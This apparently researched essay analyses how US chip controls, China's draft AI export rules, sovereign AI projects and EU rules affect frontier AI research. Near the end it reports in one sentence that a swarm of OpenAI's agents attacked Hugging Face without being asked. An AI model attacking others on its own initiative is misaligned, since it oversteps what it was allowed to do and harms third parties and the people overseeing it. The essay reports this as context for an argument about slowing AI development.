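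Cao and colleagues found that being placed on the US Entity List reduced Chinese companies' patent applications by 9.9 percent, or by 14.0 percent after adjusting for how often later patents cited them. They identified 182 listed Chinese companies in a worldwide patent database and compared those listed between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted companies that were in the same industries and had similar patenting histories. The whole decline came from companies that had worked with American inventors before their listing. Companies without such partners filed more patents than they otherwise would have, and patenting fell less at companies that already held many patents. Economists still disagree about the Entity List's effects, and other work finds that listed companies increased both research spending and patent filings.

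The results for the 2007 rule and for the Entity List are compatible. The 2007 rule cut off goods, which a company with money and engineers could try to replace. A listing could also end working relationships with people who knew things the company did not, and those relationships were harder to replace.

Losing customers had a clearer effect. According to *The Impact of the Trade War* (2024), a 10 percent increase in American tariffs on a Chinese company's exports led it to file 7.07 percent fewer patents and spend 15.4 percent less on research. The earlier formula for the research budget gives both figures if b is about 0.44 and the tariffs shrank the company's market by about 9 percent. The match may be partly luck, because patent filings fell as soon as the trade war began, but research spending did not fall until 2019. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025)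 also suggests that a shrinking American market gave Chinese technology companies less reason to innovate, though it offers this as an untested explanation for a fall in their overseas patents.

| Study | What the companies lost | Research spending | Patent applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | American goods | +49.1% | +41.3% |
| Cao and colleagues | American goods and research partners | Not measured | −9.9% |
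| *The Impact of the Trade War* | Some American sales | −15.4% | −7.07% |

### When scarcity helps and when it starves

Cotton is the classic historical case of scarcity redirecting research. The American Civil War cut off most of the American cotton that British mills depended on. India could supply more, but Indian cotton was dirtier and harder to process. W. Walker Hanlon (2015) sorted British patents by machine type and found a surge in patents for machines that cleaned and prepared cotton, the steps where Indian cotton most needed help. The new machines raised demand for Indian cotton enough for its price to recover relative to American cotton, even though Indian cotton had become relatively more plentiful.

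British inventors could respond this way because they had a substitute to work on and did not need American cotton to design a machine. An AI developer short of chips can look for ways to get more from each one, but it has to test most of those ideas by training models on the chips it is short of.

A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose a developer has H chips and uses a share s of them for experiments on efficiency. The experiments multiply the value of the remaining chips by (sH)^γ, where γ measures how productive the experiments are. The developer's effective computing power is

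(1 − s)H × (sH)^γ,

and the best share for experiments is s = γ/(1 + γ), however many chips the developer has. If γ is 1/2, it should always use a third of its chips for experiments. Halving the number of chips then reduces effective computing power to 0.5^1.5, or 35 percent of its former level, because the developer has fewer chips and also discovers fewer ways to use them well.

In this model, a chip shortage reduces efficiency research rather than encouraging it. The result changes if good ideas come from talented engineers or from papers published elsewhere, which require few chips. It also changes if a developer believes that falling far behind its rivals would ruin it, because it would then move people from other work to keep up. Chinese developers have many good engineers and read the same published research as everyone else, so halving their chips probably has a milder effect than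 the model implies.

### How large are Chinese training runs?

Researchers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese runs took about 2 × 10^25 operations. As of 20 October 2026, no released Chinese model was thought to have taken 10^26 operations to train.

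The chips needed for such runs can be estimated from the figures given earlier. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If a run lasts 90 days and achieves 40 percent of that speed on average, one chip contributes

990 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 operations.

A run of 2 × 10^25 operations then needs about 6,500 H100s, and one of 10^26 needs about 32,500. The same runs need about 43,000 and 217,000 H20s, the weaker chips that Nvidia designed for China.

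China as a whole has had enough chips for larger runs than these. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) reports that the country legally imported around 1 million downgraded Nvidia chips in 2024 alone, plus others that were smuggled in. But those chips were split among many companies, and many were used to run models for users. For a large run, a single developer needs tens of thousands of chips in one place, with fast connections between them, and many more for the experiments beforehand.

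A shortage of computing power can translate into a delay. Suppose that better methods reduce the computing power required for a given capability to a third each year. A developer with a fifth of its rival's computing power, using the same methods, would match the rival's model after

ln(5) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 1.5 years.

The measured lag is shorter. Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. A July 2025 article in AI Frontiers reported no significant gap on technical benchmarks. Chinese developers may therefore have used their computing power more efficiently than the leaders. They may also have learned from American models through distillation, or the benchmarks may miss abilities in which they are further behind. These estimates don't show how short the lag would be if Chinese developers could buy any chip they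 wanted.

### More efficiency research and more open models

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese research shifted towards saving computing power after the 2022 chip controls. The share of work on compressing models, running them efficiently and adapting them with little extra training rose relative to other subjects. A change in research topics does not show that total progress increased. Researchers who can't get enough chips for large experiments may choose these topics because they require smaller experiments.

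Jin and colleagues also counted how often developers made their own working copies of language-model projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Around major American policy events, the number rose by 0.143 copies a week for the average Chinese project and by 0.012 for the average American one. The cause is uncertain because OpenAI released ChatGPT only weeks after the October 2022 controls, and interest in language models would have surged in China without any restriction. Jin and colleagues point out that Chinese policy already favoured open-source software before the controls.

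A shortage of chips may nevertheless encourage developers to publish their models' weights. A developer that hosts its own model needs chips to answer every request. After DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its R1 model in early 2025, it had to restrict access to its online service, presumably because it lacked the chips to meet demand. Chinese cloud companies had also built almost no AI data centres outside China, according to AI Frontiers. If a developer publishes the weights instead, foreign users can run the model on their own chips, including American ones that the developer could not buy.

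A developer that publishes its model's weights gains users it could not have served itself, but most of them pay it nothing. ChinaTalk describes this as trading revenue for adoption and reputation. The trade also weakens the market-size effect, because a developer that earns little from foreign users has little financial reason to slow its research when it can no longer reach them. It could still lose the trust of outside programmers, who improve published models and build products on them. Jin and colleagues report tests in which the best versions adapted by outsiders repeatedly matched or beat the official releases of the same size.

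### Two readings of DeepSeek

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 performed close to leading American models. DeepSeek trained both on H800s, whose only handicap was slower connections between chips, so the results show that its engineers could work around slow connections. They are much weaker evidence about the 2023 rule's limits on computing power, though many commentators took the models as proof that chip controls had failed.

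Others read DeepSeek as proof that computing power still limits Chinese developers. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that "money has never been the problem for us" and blamed the ban on advanced chips instead. The limits on DeepSeek's service after R1 support his claim. But AI Frontiers cites media reports that as many as 80 percent of the AI chips in China's data centres may have been idle, partly because state-owned companies bought chips they could not use well. If so, China's best developers might have been short of chips even though the country had enough.

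Both readings can be true, since controls can slow a developer without stopping it from building an excellent model. The relevant comparison is between DeepSeek and a DeepSeek that had more chips, but commentators who call the controls a failure usually compare it with its American rivals. If, as Liang said, money was never the constraint, losing foreign customers would have had little effect on DeepSeek's research at the time, whereas losing chips affected it directly. Losing foreign customers would have more effect on the research of a developer that depends on sales to pay for its next model.

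### Beijing and the H200

The United States eased its review of some chip sales to China in January 2026, but Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's H200. That chip has the same processing speed as the H100 and more memory, so it can replace six or seven H20s in training. A government that thought the next year or two of frontier AI development would decide the race would presumably have welcomed every H200 it could get. Beijing's reluctance is evidence that Chinese officials were not racing as hard as some Americans assume.

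They may also have been planning for the longer term. A Chinese developer that relies on American chips can lose them again whenever Washington changes its rules. Chinese chip makers need orders to pay for better designs, much like the domestic suppliers in the study of the 2007 rule. AI Frontiers cites an American estimate that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, would produce only 200,000 AI chips in 2025. At that level of output, turning away better foreign chips would slow Chinese model developers for some years in exchange for a stronger chip industry later.

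The developers may also not have shared the officials' preference. Liang wanted more advanced chips, and government discouragement is weaker than a ban. The episode is therefore some evidence of how urgent frontier AI seemed to officials in Beijing, but little evidence of how hard DeepSeek or Alibaba was trying to catch up.

### Did customers switch to Chinese models in June?

When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026, some of its customers had a reason to consider Chinese models. Z.ai, a Beijing developer, released GLM-5.2 one day after the American order. The timing may have helped the model find users, but Z.ai can't have developed it in response to the order, since nearly all the work must have come earlier.

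Reports of customers switching to Chinese models cite OpenRouter, a service that passes programmers' requests to models from many developers and publishes how much text each model processes. Chinese models reportedly gained a larger share of this traffic. But OpenRouter's users can change models very easily, and many choose it for that reason. Its figures don't include large companies that buy directly from a developer, and switching takes those companies more work.

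Traffic also differs greatly from revenue. Suppose that Chinese models process 40 percent of the tokens on a platform and that American models cost ten times as much per token. The Chinese share of spending is then

0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 × 10) ≈ 6 percent.

If half of the Chinese models' traffic goes to independent companies that run the published weights without paying the developers, the developers receive only about 3 percent of the spending.

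In the contest described earlier, a rival that picks up a restricted company's customers works harder because its prize has grown. A shortage of chips can weaken or reverse this effect in the short run. Imagine a Chinese developer that uses 60 percent of its chips to serve customers and 40 percent for research. If usage rises by a quarter and it can't get more chips, serving customers takes 75 percent and leaves 25 percent for research, a cut of more than a third. The new revenue helps only if the developer can spend it on more chips or staff. It could raise prices, turn some customers away or let other companies host its model, but each of these reduces what it gains from the new customers.

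Customers who switched in June also had good reason to switch back when Fable 5 returned. A lasting ban on foreign users would give Chinese developers more time to win them over, and more confidence that a larger foreign market would last until their next models were ready. Their efforts to build stronger models would then depend on how many chips they could get.

### China's own market limit

On 16 October 2026, Beijing proposed new limits on what its own AI developers may export. China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Announcement 48 from the Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) would add 40 technologies to this catalogue, of which 23 concern AI and the rest concern medicine and solar power. The ministry issued the announcement jointly with the Ministry of Science and Technology and invited comments until 15 November.

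The licence requirements were still a draft in early December. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), a law firm's note posted on 1 December, says officials will settle the final scope after the comment period. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) also called the requirements a proposal on 3 December.

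One part took effect immediately. Since 16 October, a company has had to register before it exports any of the 40 technologies, even if the export had already begun. It must register if it transfers ownership of the technology to a foreigner, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control, and the ministry can add other cases. The company has to give the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected price. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) stresses that registering is different from getting permission, so a developer has to file paperwork and give up some privacy but loses no sales. ChinaTalk suggests that Beijing wants the data to decide what to license.

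Under the draft, a developer would need a licence to export the core technology of any model that meets at least one of these conditions:

- its training took 10^26 operations or more;
- it has 2 trillion parameters or more;
- it ranks in the global top ten at the time of export.

Core technology includes the weights, source code and architecture, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). ChinaTalk also lists techniques for improving training and for running models faster. The draft restricts some AI agents, chip designs and techniques for linking more than 10,000 AI chips as well. It bans exports of a few technologies entirely, including software that uses AI to write and disguise malicious code for attacks on critical systems.

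The draft would close off much less of the foreign market than these conditions suggest, because foreigners could still use models that run in China. A ministry spokesperson explained that the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, according to the state broadcaster's interview transcript (央视新闻, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026). A foreigner who sends questions to a model in China receives the answers but not the technology.

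| How a foreign user gets a restricted model | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an app, a website or an online connection to the developer's servers | No licence needed under the model rule |
| In a lightweight version on the user's own device | No licence needed under the model rule |
| By downloading weights that the developer newly publishes | Automatic licence for the developer |
| From the developer's own cloud servers abroad | Licence needed, possibly automatic |
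| On the foreign customer's own large servers | Licence needed |

Only the last method clearly makes the developer depend on a decision it cannot predict. Banks, governments and other customers that refuse to send their data to China may insist on this method. A developer that earns a tenth of its revenue from such installations would risk at most that tenth. The American rules could make the draft more costly, because a Chinese developer can serve foreigners online without a licence from Beijing but needs chips to do so, and the American rule of November 2026 limits how many advanced chips it can rent outside China.

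### Publish early or stay below the line

The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. ChinaTalk says this gives developers a reason to hurry, because a large model published before the rule is final would be exempt. Hurrying would lead to earlier releases but not necessarily faster research, since a developer might shorten its testing or publish a model it had meant to keep for paying customers. The incentive is weak if developers trust the promise of automatic licences for later releases, which the ministry says could go ahead almost as soon as a company reports them. It is stronger if they doubt this or expect the policy to change.

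The conditions also differ in how easily a developer can avoid them. Few Chinese developers could meet the computing condition soon. If the largest Chinese training run doubled every six months from 2 × 10^25 operations, it would take about 14 months to reach 10^26. By ChinaTalk's count, the parameter condition already applies to four models released since mid-2024, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and two of Alibaba's Qwen models. DeepSeek and Z.ai have models at or near 1 trillion parameters and could meet the parameter condition with their next releases.

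So many Chinese models approach the parameter limit while remaining far below the computing limit because of how developers save computing power. They divide a model into parts and use only a few parts for each token. Training takes roughly six operations for every parameter in use and every token of training text. One of the Qwen models has 2.4 trillion parameters and, judging by its name, uses 95 billion at a time. If Alibaba trained it on 35 trillion tokens, which is an illustrative figure, the run took

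6 × 95 × 10^9 × 35 × 10^12 ≈ 2 × 10^25 operations.

The model would exceed the parameter limit while using only a fifth of the computing power allowed. A developer could cut such a model to 1.9 trillion parameters by leaving out some of its parts, while still keeping 95 billion in use at a time and using just as much computing power for training. The smaller model would probably be a little less capable. As with the chips Nvidia designed for the American thresholds, the rule would change the product's design but hardly affect the amount of research behind it.

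A developer can't avoid the top-ten condition in the same way without making a worse model. It also can't be sure when the condition applies. ChinaTalk notes that the draft names no ranking body and lets officials consider overall performance, special abilities, safety, training efficiency or how much people use a model, so a cheap and popular model could qualify even if it were far from the frontier. The condition depends on a model's rank at the time of export, and a model may drop out of the top ten as newer ones appear. If a developer is willing to wait, the condition might delay some foreign installations by months instead of preventing them.

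In the earlier threshold example, a developer abandoned a more capable model because it would have lost all its foreign customers for that model. Under China's draft, a developer could still serve most of those customers, so it would have little reason to do the same. The incentive to abandon the model would be stronger if Beijing later restricted online access or refused licences for new open-weight releases.

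The draft could also affect research by making Chinese start-ups harder to sell to foreign buyers. Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that had moved to Singapore, and Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a security review. ChinaTalk explains that under the draft, a sale of this kind would need an export licence even if the company had moved abroad. Founders and early investors often hope to be paid through a sale to a larger company. If foreign buyers can no longer count on completing a purchase, Chinese start-ups that work on the listed technologies are worth less to investors and may have trouble raising money. This would have little effect on Alibaba and other large developers, which don't plan to sell themselves.

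## Do European and other developers gain from the restrictions?

Foreign customers who can't rely on American models, and don't want to depend on China either, may pay for a supplier closer to home. In the contest model, a rival works harder when it picks up a restricted company's customers, and the gain can be large for a small company. If Anthropic lost its foreign customers and 5 percent of the $28 billion a year they spend went to the French developer Mistral, Mistral would gain $1.4 billion a year, about 40 percent of what it raised from investors in September 2026. But more demand for local suppliers doesn't necessarily lead to more frontier capability work, because a local supplier may be able to satisfy these customers with a model well short of the best, or with one that somebody else developed.

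### What worried customers buy

Before the June 2026 order, some governments already feared losing access to American technology. In April the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, described fears of "kill switches" in that technology as one reason many governments wanted more control over their data (CNAS (2026)). After the order, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight, according to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). Rieger's *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* (2026) quotes Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, calling the order a "massive wake-up call". Cohere competes with Anthropic, so Gomez had a commercial interest in that view.

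A customer that worries about losing access to an American model may still keep using it. Suppose the American model is worth $10 million a year to a company, after paying for it, and a local model is worth $7 million. If a cutoff would cost the company $20 million, it should switch once it puts the yearly chance of one above 15 percent (3 ÷ 20). But it could also keep the American model and prepare a local one as a backup. If the backup costs $500,000 a year and reduces the damage from a cutoff to $4 million, this is the best choice when the yearly chance of a cutoff is between about 3 and 62 percent.

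The local supplier then earns a small fee instead of the company's main AI budget. Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey recommend this kind of arrangement, with at least two independent suppliers and an open-weight model whose weights the customer stores itself. If that model is free to download, its developer may earn nothing from it.

### Mistral's money and chips

Mistral raised about $3.4 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of about $24 billion, according to Tech.eu's *Mistral unveils le Chonk* (2026). A year earlier, investors led by the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML had valued it at €11.7 billion, or nearly $14 billion. The June order may have contributed to this increase of about 75 percent. But Anthropic, which the order restricted, became about eight times as valuable over roughly the same period, so Mistral's higher valuation is poor evidence that it gained from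 the order.

Two of Mistral's best-known contracts also predate June 2026. The shipping company CMA CGM announced in April 2025 that it would spend €100 million with Mistral over five years. That averages €20 million a year, which could pay for only a very small part of a frontier training programme. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement, which makes it easier to order Mistral's products but does not by itself show how much the ministry will buy.

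Mistral released Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters, in preview on 6 October 2026. It trained the model on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres, according to IO+'s *Mistral Large 4* (2026). For Large 3, released ten months earlier, Mistral used 3,000 of the older H200s. The newer chips are about two and a half times as fast, so the computing power of the training cluster roughly tripled (3,800 × 2.5 ÷ 3,000 ≈ 3.2). Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 3.8 times in ten months. If Mistral trained both models for equally long, the computing power it used grew slightly more slowly than that.

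The size of the run is uncertain, because its length is not known. On the assumptions used earlier for Chinese developers, 90 days at 40 percent of peak speed, it comes to

3,800 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3 × 10^25 operations.

That is slightly more than the estimate for the largest Chinese runs and about a third of the 10^26 threshold in China's draft rule.

Mistral raised the $3.4 billion only weeks before it released Large 4, so the model can't be used to judge what the new money will buy. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a cluster of 100,000 processors, a typical size for frontier work in 2026, at $3 billion to $5 billion. At those prices, the whole $3.4 billion would buy 68,000 to 113,000 processors and leave nothing for staff or for serving customers. Mistral also plans to have a gigawatt of computing capacity by 2030. A data centre of that size costs nearly $40 billion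 by Woodward and Rogoyski's figures, about twelve times what Mistral raised in September. The largest AI data centres are already approaching a gigawatt, according to Epoch AI, so even if Mistral finds the money, it will have in 2030 roughly what the largest American developers have now.

### How far Large 4 is from the frontier

Mistral claimed that Large 4 "significantly outperforms" any open-weight model from the United States or Europe and beats closed frontier models in a few areas, such as locating objects in images. Its overall ability looks less impressive on an independent index from the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026), which combines nine evaluations into a single score. The company published a new version of the index on 27 October. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* page gives Large 4's score on a minor revision of that version, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI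 Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports the highest score in November.

| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic, United States | 65 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic, United States | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, United States | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google, United States | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, China | 46 |
| Large 4 | Mistral, France | 26 |
| Medium 3.5 | Mistral, France | 5 |

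Mistral's Large 4 is a big advance on its earlier model but is still far behind the leaders. According to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, it does best in office-type knowledge work, scoring about 41, and worst in science and coding, scoring 13 and 19. Science and coding probably matter most to a developer that wants to use its model for AI research, so Mistral gains less from using its own model than Anthropic gains from using its own.

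Mistral is also 20 points behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Moonshot used no more computing power than other Chinese developers, the final training run can't explain that gap. Moonshot may have had more chips for earlier experiments, had more experience, or learned from stronger models through distillation. In any of these cases, Mistral would need more than a bigger cluster to catch up.

A customer worried only about US restrictions can get a stronger open-weight model from China than from Mistral. Mistral's most secure customers are those that refuse both American and Chinese suppliers. China's draft export rule could enlarge that group by making access to future Chinese models less certain. But customers that insist on a European supplier have few alternatives to Mistral, which gives it less reason to improve its models for them.

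Some of Mistral's customers may not care whether their model is European. Mistral has begun to offer models from other developers, according to Tech.eu, and Artificial Analysis lists Z.ai's GLM-5.2 among the models Mistral serves. A bank that wants its data to stay in Europe might be content with a Chinese model on French servers. Mistral could spend its earnings from such a customer on its own research, but the customer would be paying for European hosting rather than European frontier work.

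### Local models and borrowed weights

Other suppliers publicized models within days of the June order. Z.ai promoted GLM-5.2 as a model without borders, and a day later the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model it had built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Tokyo company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", according to Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*. They regard the announcements as responses to the order, which is plausible for the marketing but not for the models.

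Sakana is known for methods that combine existing models, so a strong product from Sakana doesn't necessarily show that it trained a frontier model. The slogan would also be an overstatement if the product depended on another company's model. A new order could still cut off Sakana's customers if that model ran on American servers. The customers would be much safer if Sakana held a copy of the weights, but someone else would have done most of the frontier work.

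Two national models show the same division of labour. In late 2025, Singapore's national programme switched to Qwen as the base for a version of its Southeast Asian model. A university and a technology company in the United Arab Emirates also started from a Qwen model to build K2-Think, released in September 2025, and trained it further to reason step by step. This was real research, and it cost far less than training a new model from scratch. But both projects were under way before the June 2026 order, so it can't have caused them, and neither advanced the frontier of AI capability.

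CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 government-backed projects in 67 countries intended to make a country less dependent on others for AI. Most model projects with a disclosed starting point adapted a foreign open-weight model, and three fifths of those models are American. About 40 percent of all model projects, a record share, trained a model from scratch, partly because governments worried about being cut off. About two thirds of the models trained from scratch have fewer than 70 billion parameters, and CNAS judges all of them far behind the frontier.

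South Korea's A.X K1 is among the larger ones. A group led by SK Telecom trained it on up to 1,536 of Nvidia's H200 chips for about 73 days, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*. It uses 33 billion parameters at a time, and its developers trained it on about 10 trillion tokens, so the run took roughly

6 × 33 × 10^9 × 10 × 10^12 ≈ 2 × 10^24 operations,

a tenth of the estimate for the largest Chinese runs. Such models can still be useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted the national model Apertus to translate confidential documents, and it did this better than one of Meta's Llama models.

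American companies also earn money from other countries' efforts to rely less on American AI. More than three fifths of the projects have a disclosed foreign partner, and four fifths of those have an American one. Nvidia supplies chips for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects. A government that builds a data centre to avoid relying on American models therefore often buys the chips from an American company, which gives that company more reason to invest in better ones.

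### Why most states can't train at the frontier

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that training frontier models is unrealistic for countries that start with little or no AI industry, mainly because the cost keeps rising. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of the largest training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 (90 percent confidence interval: 2.0 to 2.9). Epoch AI puts growth in recent years at a factor of 3.5 a year. Woodward and Rogoyski use both figures and expect single runs to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

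Woodward and Rogoyski also write that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI. They took the figure from CNAS, which relied on a June 2025 Epoch AI page about the location of large clusters. The figure was more than a year old when they used it, and a cluster's location doesn't show who owns it or who may use it. A somewhat lower share would not weaken their argument much. Their cost figures for data centres are less certain, since some come from a consultancy's website. They published the paper as a draft, without peer review.

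Developers who trail the leaders by two years can spend much less than those who keep up. Woodward and Rogoyski report that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, which reduces it to an eighth over two years. Epoch AI estimates that chips also improve by 49 percent a year in performance per dollar, which divides the cost by a further 2.2 over the same period. At these rates, a model that costs $2 billion to train today would cost about $110 million in two years. Customers who mainly want protection against a cutoff may be satisfied with such a model, so their spending is more likely to fund models that follow the frontier than models that advance it.

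### Could Europe do it together?

The argument for a joint European effort is that countries could share the cost of frontier training they can't afford separately. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has proposed a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory, which would cost tens of billions of euros. The European Union's InvestAI programme aims to mobilise €200 billion and help build four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 processors each. Compared with these sums, a training run costing $1 billion to $3 billion is affordable.

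The chips would also suffice, at least for a time. By the earlier estimate, 100,000 H100s running for 90 days perform about 3 × 10^26 operations, roughly ten times the estimate for Large 4. Europe has also jointly funded an expensive alternative to American technology before. It built the Galileo satellite navigation system because the United States could deny access to GPS in a crisis, a precedent that Woodward and Rogoyski discuss themselves.

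But navigation satellites remain useful for many years, while a frontier model may fall behind within months. Suppose that Europe set aside $20 billion for training runs alone and began with a $2 billion run in 2027. If costs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, the money would pay for three yearly runs, at a total of $18.3 billion. At a factor of 3.5, it would cover only two, because the third would cost $24.5 billion. To continue, the project would need customers or a much larger public budget. Cost growth may slow, since developers are running into limits on electricity, capital and data, and that would make a joint effort more realistic.

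The €200 billion is a target, not money spent. Private companies have pledged much of it, and the public fund for gigafactories is €20 billion. Governments that share the cost will probably want sites in their own countries and computing time for their own researchers, but training a frontier model requires most of the chips to be in one place for months. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data centre has about 550,000 accelerators, more than all the planned gigafactories would have together. Europe would still depend on imported chips, which an American input limit could restrict.

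European industrial electricity costs about twice as much as American, but the extra expense is small compared with the cost of chips. A cluster of 100,000 processors draws about 150 megawatts. If electricity costs $80 more per megawatt-hour, the cluster costs about $105 million more a year to run. That is roughly a tenth of the yearly cost of its chips, assuming they cost $4 billion and last four years. A joint European effort could probably pay for one frontier model, but it is much less clear that it could do so year after year, or attract people who know how to build one.

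### When European rules keep products out

European rules can also take customers away from American developers, at least temporarily. In 2023 OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after Italy's data protection authority objected to how the service handled personal data. Several other AI products launched later in the European Union than in the United States.

| Product | United States | European Union | Delay |
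|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | About 4 months |
| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | About 18 months |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | About 5 months |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | Under 3 months |

Google held back Bard while Irish regulators asked for more information about privacy, and Apple blamed an EU competition law for its delay. The companies themselves decided how to comply, and a company can find it convenient to blame a regulator for a product that isn't ready. All four delays were to releases, so they are not evidence that any of the companies postponed research.

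The likely effect on research is small. If the European Union accounts for 15 percent of a model's expected sales, and a delay takes up three of the twelve months in which the model sells well, the developer loses 3.75 percent of the total. At the elasticities of 0.23 to 1 found in the drug studies, research results would fall by about 1 to 4 percent.

Meta went further in July 2024, when it said it would not release its coming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the European Union. It released them elsewhere that September, and its April 2025 licence for the multimodal Llama 4 models again excluded European companies. Meta therefore kept developing these models even though it had chosen to give up the European market for them. But because it published the weights for free, it lost less revenue than a company that sells access would have.

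A European rule also differs from an export control because it applies to everyone who sells in Europe, and a developer can usually keep its customers by complying. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that developers of such models have to assess risks, test the models against attacks and report serious incidents. If the estimate for Large 4 is roughly right, Mistral must do this too, with far less money than its American rivals. In July 2025, its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, and other European business leaders asked for a two-year pause in the Act. Mistral may gain some customers when an American product arrives late, but only those who don't choose another American model already on sale in Europe.

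## Would a protected lead make the leading developers slow down?

A restriction could also slow research even if developers lose no customers or supplies. Some supporters of American chip controls argue that if the controls hold back Chinese developers, the leading American developers can spend more time on safety without losing their lead. But a developer with a protected lead could also use it to get further ahead.

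### From winning the race to buying time

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, at first defended chip controls as a way to beat China in AI, not as a way to slow down. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, he expected AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to need millions of chips and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. He argued that if China could get that many chips, both it and the United States would have such AI, and China might put more of it to military use. If China could not, only the United States and its allies would have it, at least for a while. Because AI can help build better AI, they might then turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

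A country gets a lasting lead of this kind by moving fast while it is ahead. Amodei also observed that when a new method makes training cheaper, companies spend all the savings on smarter models, because they expect such models to be worth so much. If developers treat spare time the way they treat spare money, a protected lead will not slow them down.

The safety argument came a few months later. In *The urgency of interpretability*, Amodei (2025) presented export controls as a "security buffer" for research into what happens inside AI models, research that was falling behind the models' abilities. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) made both arguments. It said that in a close race, companies would feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate them. Anthropic therefore wanted a lead of 12 to 24 months. But it also expected an advantage in computing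 power to grow by itself. More chips allow more experiments and better models help build their successors, so the advantage grows this way only if the leader keeps building models.

By September, Amodei (2026) wanted the leading developers to slow down, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. And in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, without being asked. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, but that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China. He therefore wanted that lead to be "as large as possible".

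He proposed that companies take enough time to make each model safe, without asking anyone to stop training models. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would confirm that they had taken that time. Anthropic committed to admitting such evaluators. Coordination among companies in democratic countries, and later with China, would limit the speed of progress.

### How much time does a lead buy?

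Suppose the American leaders are L months ahead and slow to a fraction s of their normal speed, while Chinese developers carry on as before. The gap then closes by 1 − s months every month, so it lasts for L/(1 − s) months. By the end, the leaders are behind their own original schedule by

(1 − s) × L/(1 − s) = L months.

Rivals will catch up once the leading developers' total delay equals their lead, however gradually they slow down. Epoch AI estimates that lead at seven months, well short of the year or two that Amodei wants.

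But Chinese developers might slow down too, since they learn from American models. If a share f of any American slowdown passes through to them, a lead of L months allows a delay of L/(1 − f) months. For example, if half of the slowdown passes through, a seven-month lead allows a delay of 14 months.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives some reason to expect a large effect of this kind. It cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese counterparts. That alone should put the Americans 13 months ahead, but distillation lets Chinese developers recover about half of that lead. They can also buy training data more cheaply once it is a few months old, and copy methods that others have already tested. Developers who follow the leaders this closely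 would lose some speed if the leaders slowed down.

On the same figures, the leaders could give up a lot of computing power and keep most of their lead. A sixteenfold advantage in computing power is four doublings, so each doubling adds about three months. An American industry that used only half of its chips would lose roughly three months of its lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold advantage gives a lead of one to two years, so by that estimate halving would lose between four and seven months.

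All these figures depend on limited evidence about how much Chinese developers gain from American models, and that gain may be changing. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic reports early signs that its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. If the defences hold, the lead could grow without anyone speeding up, but any American slowdown would also slow Chinese developers less.

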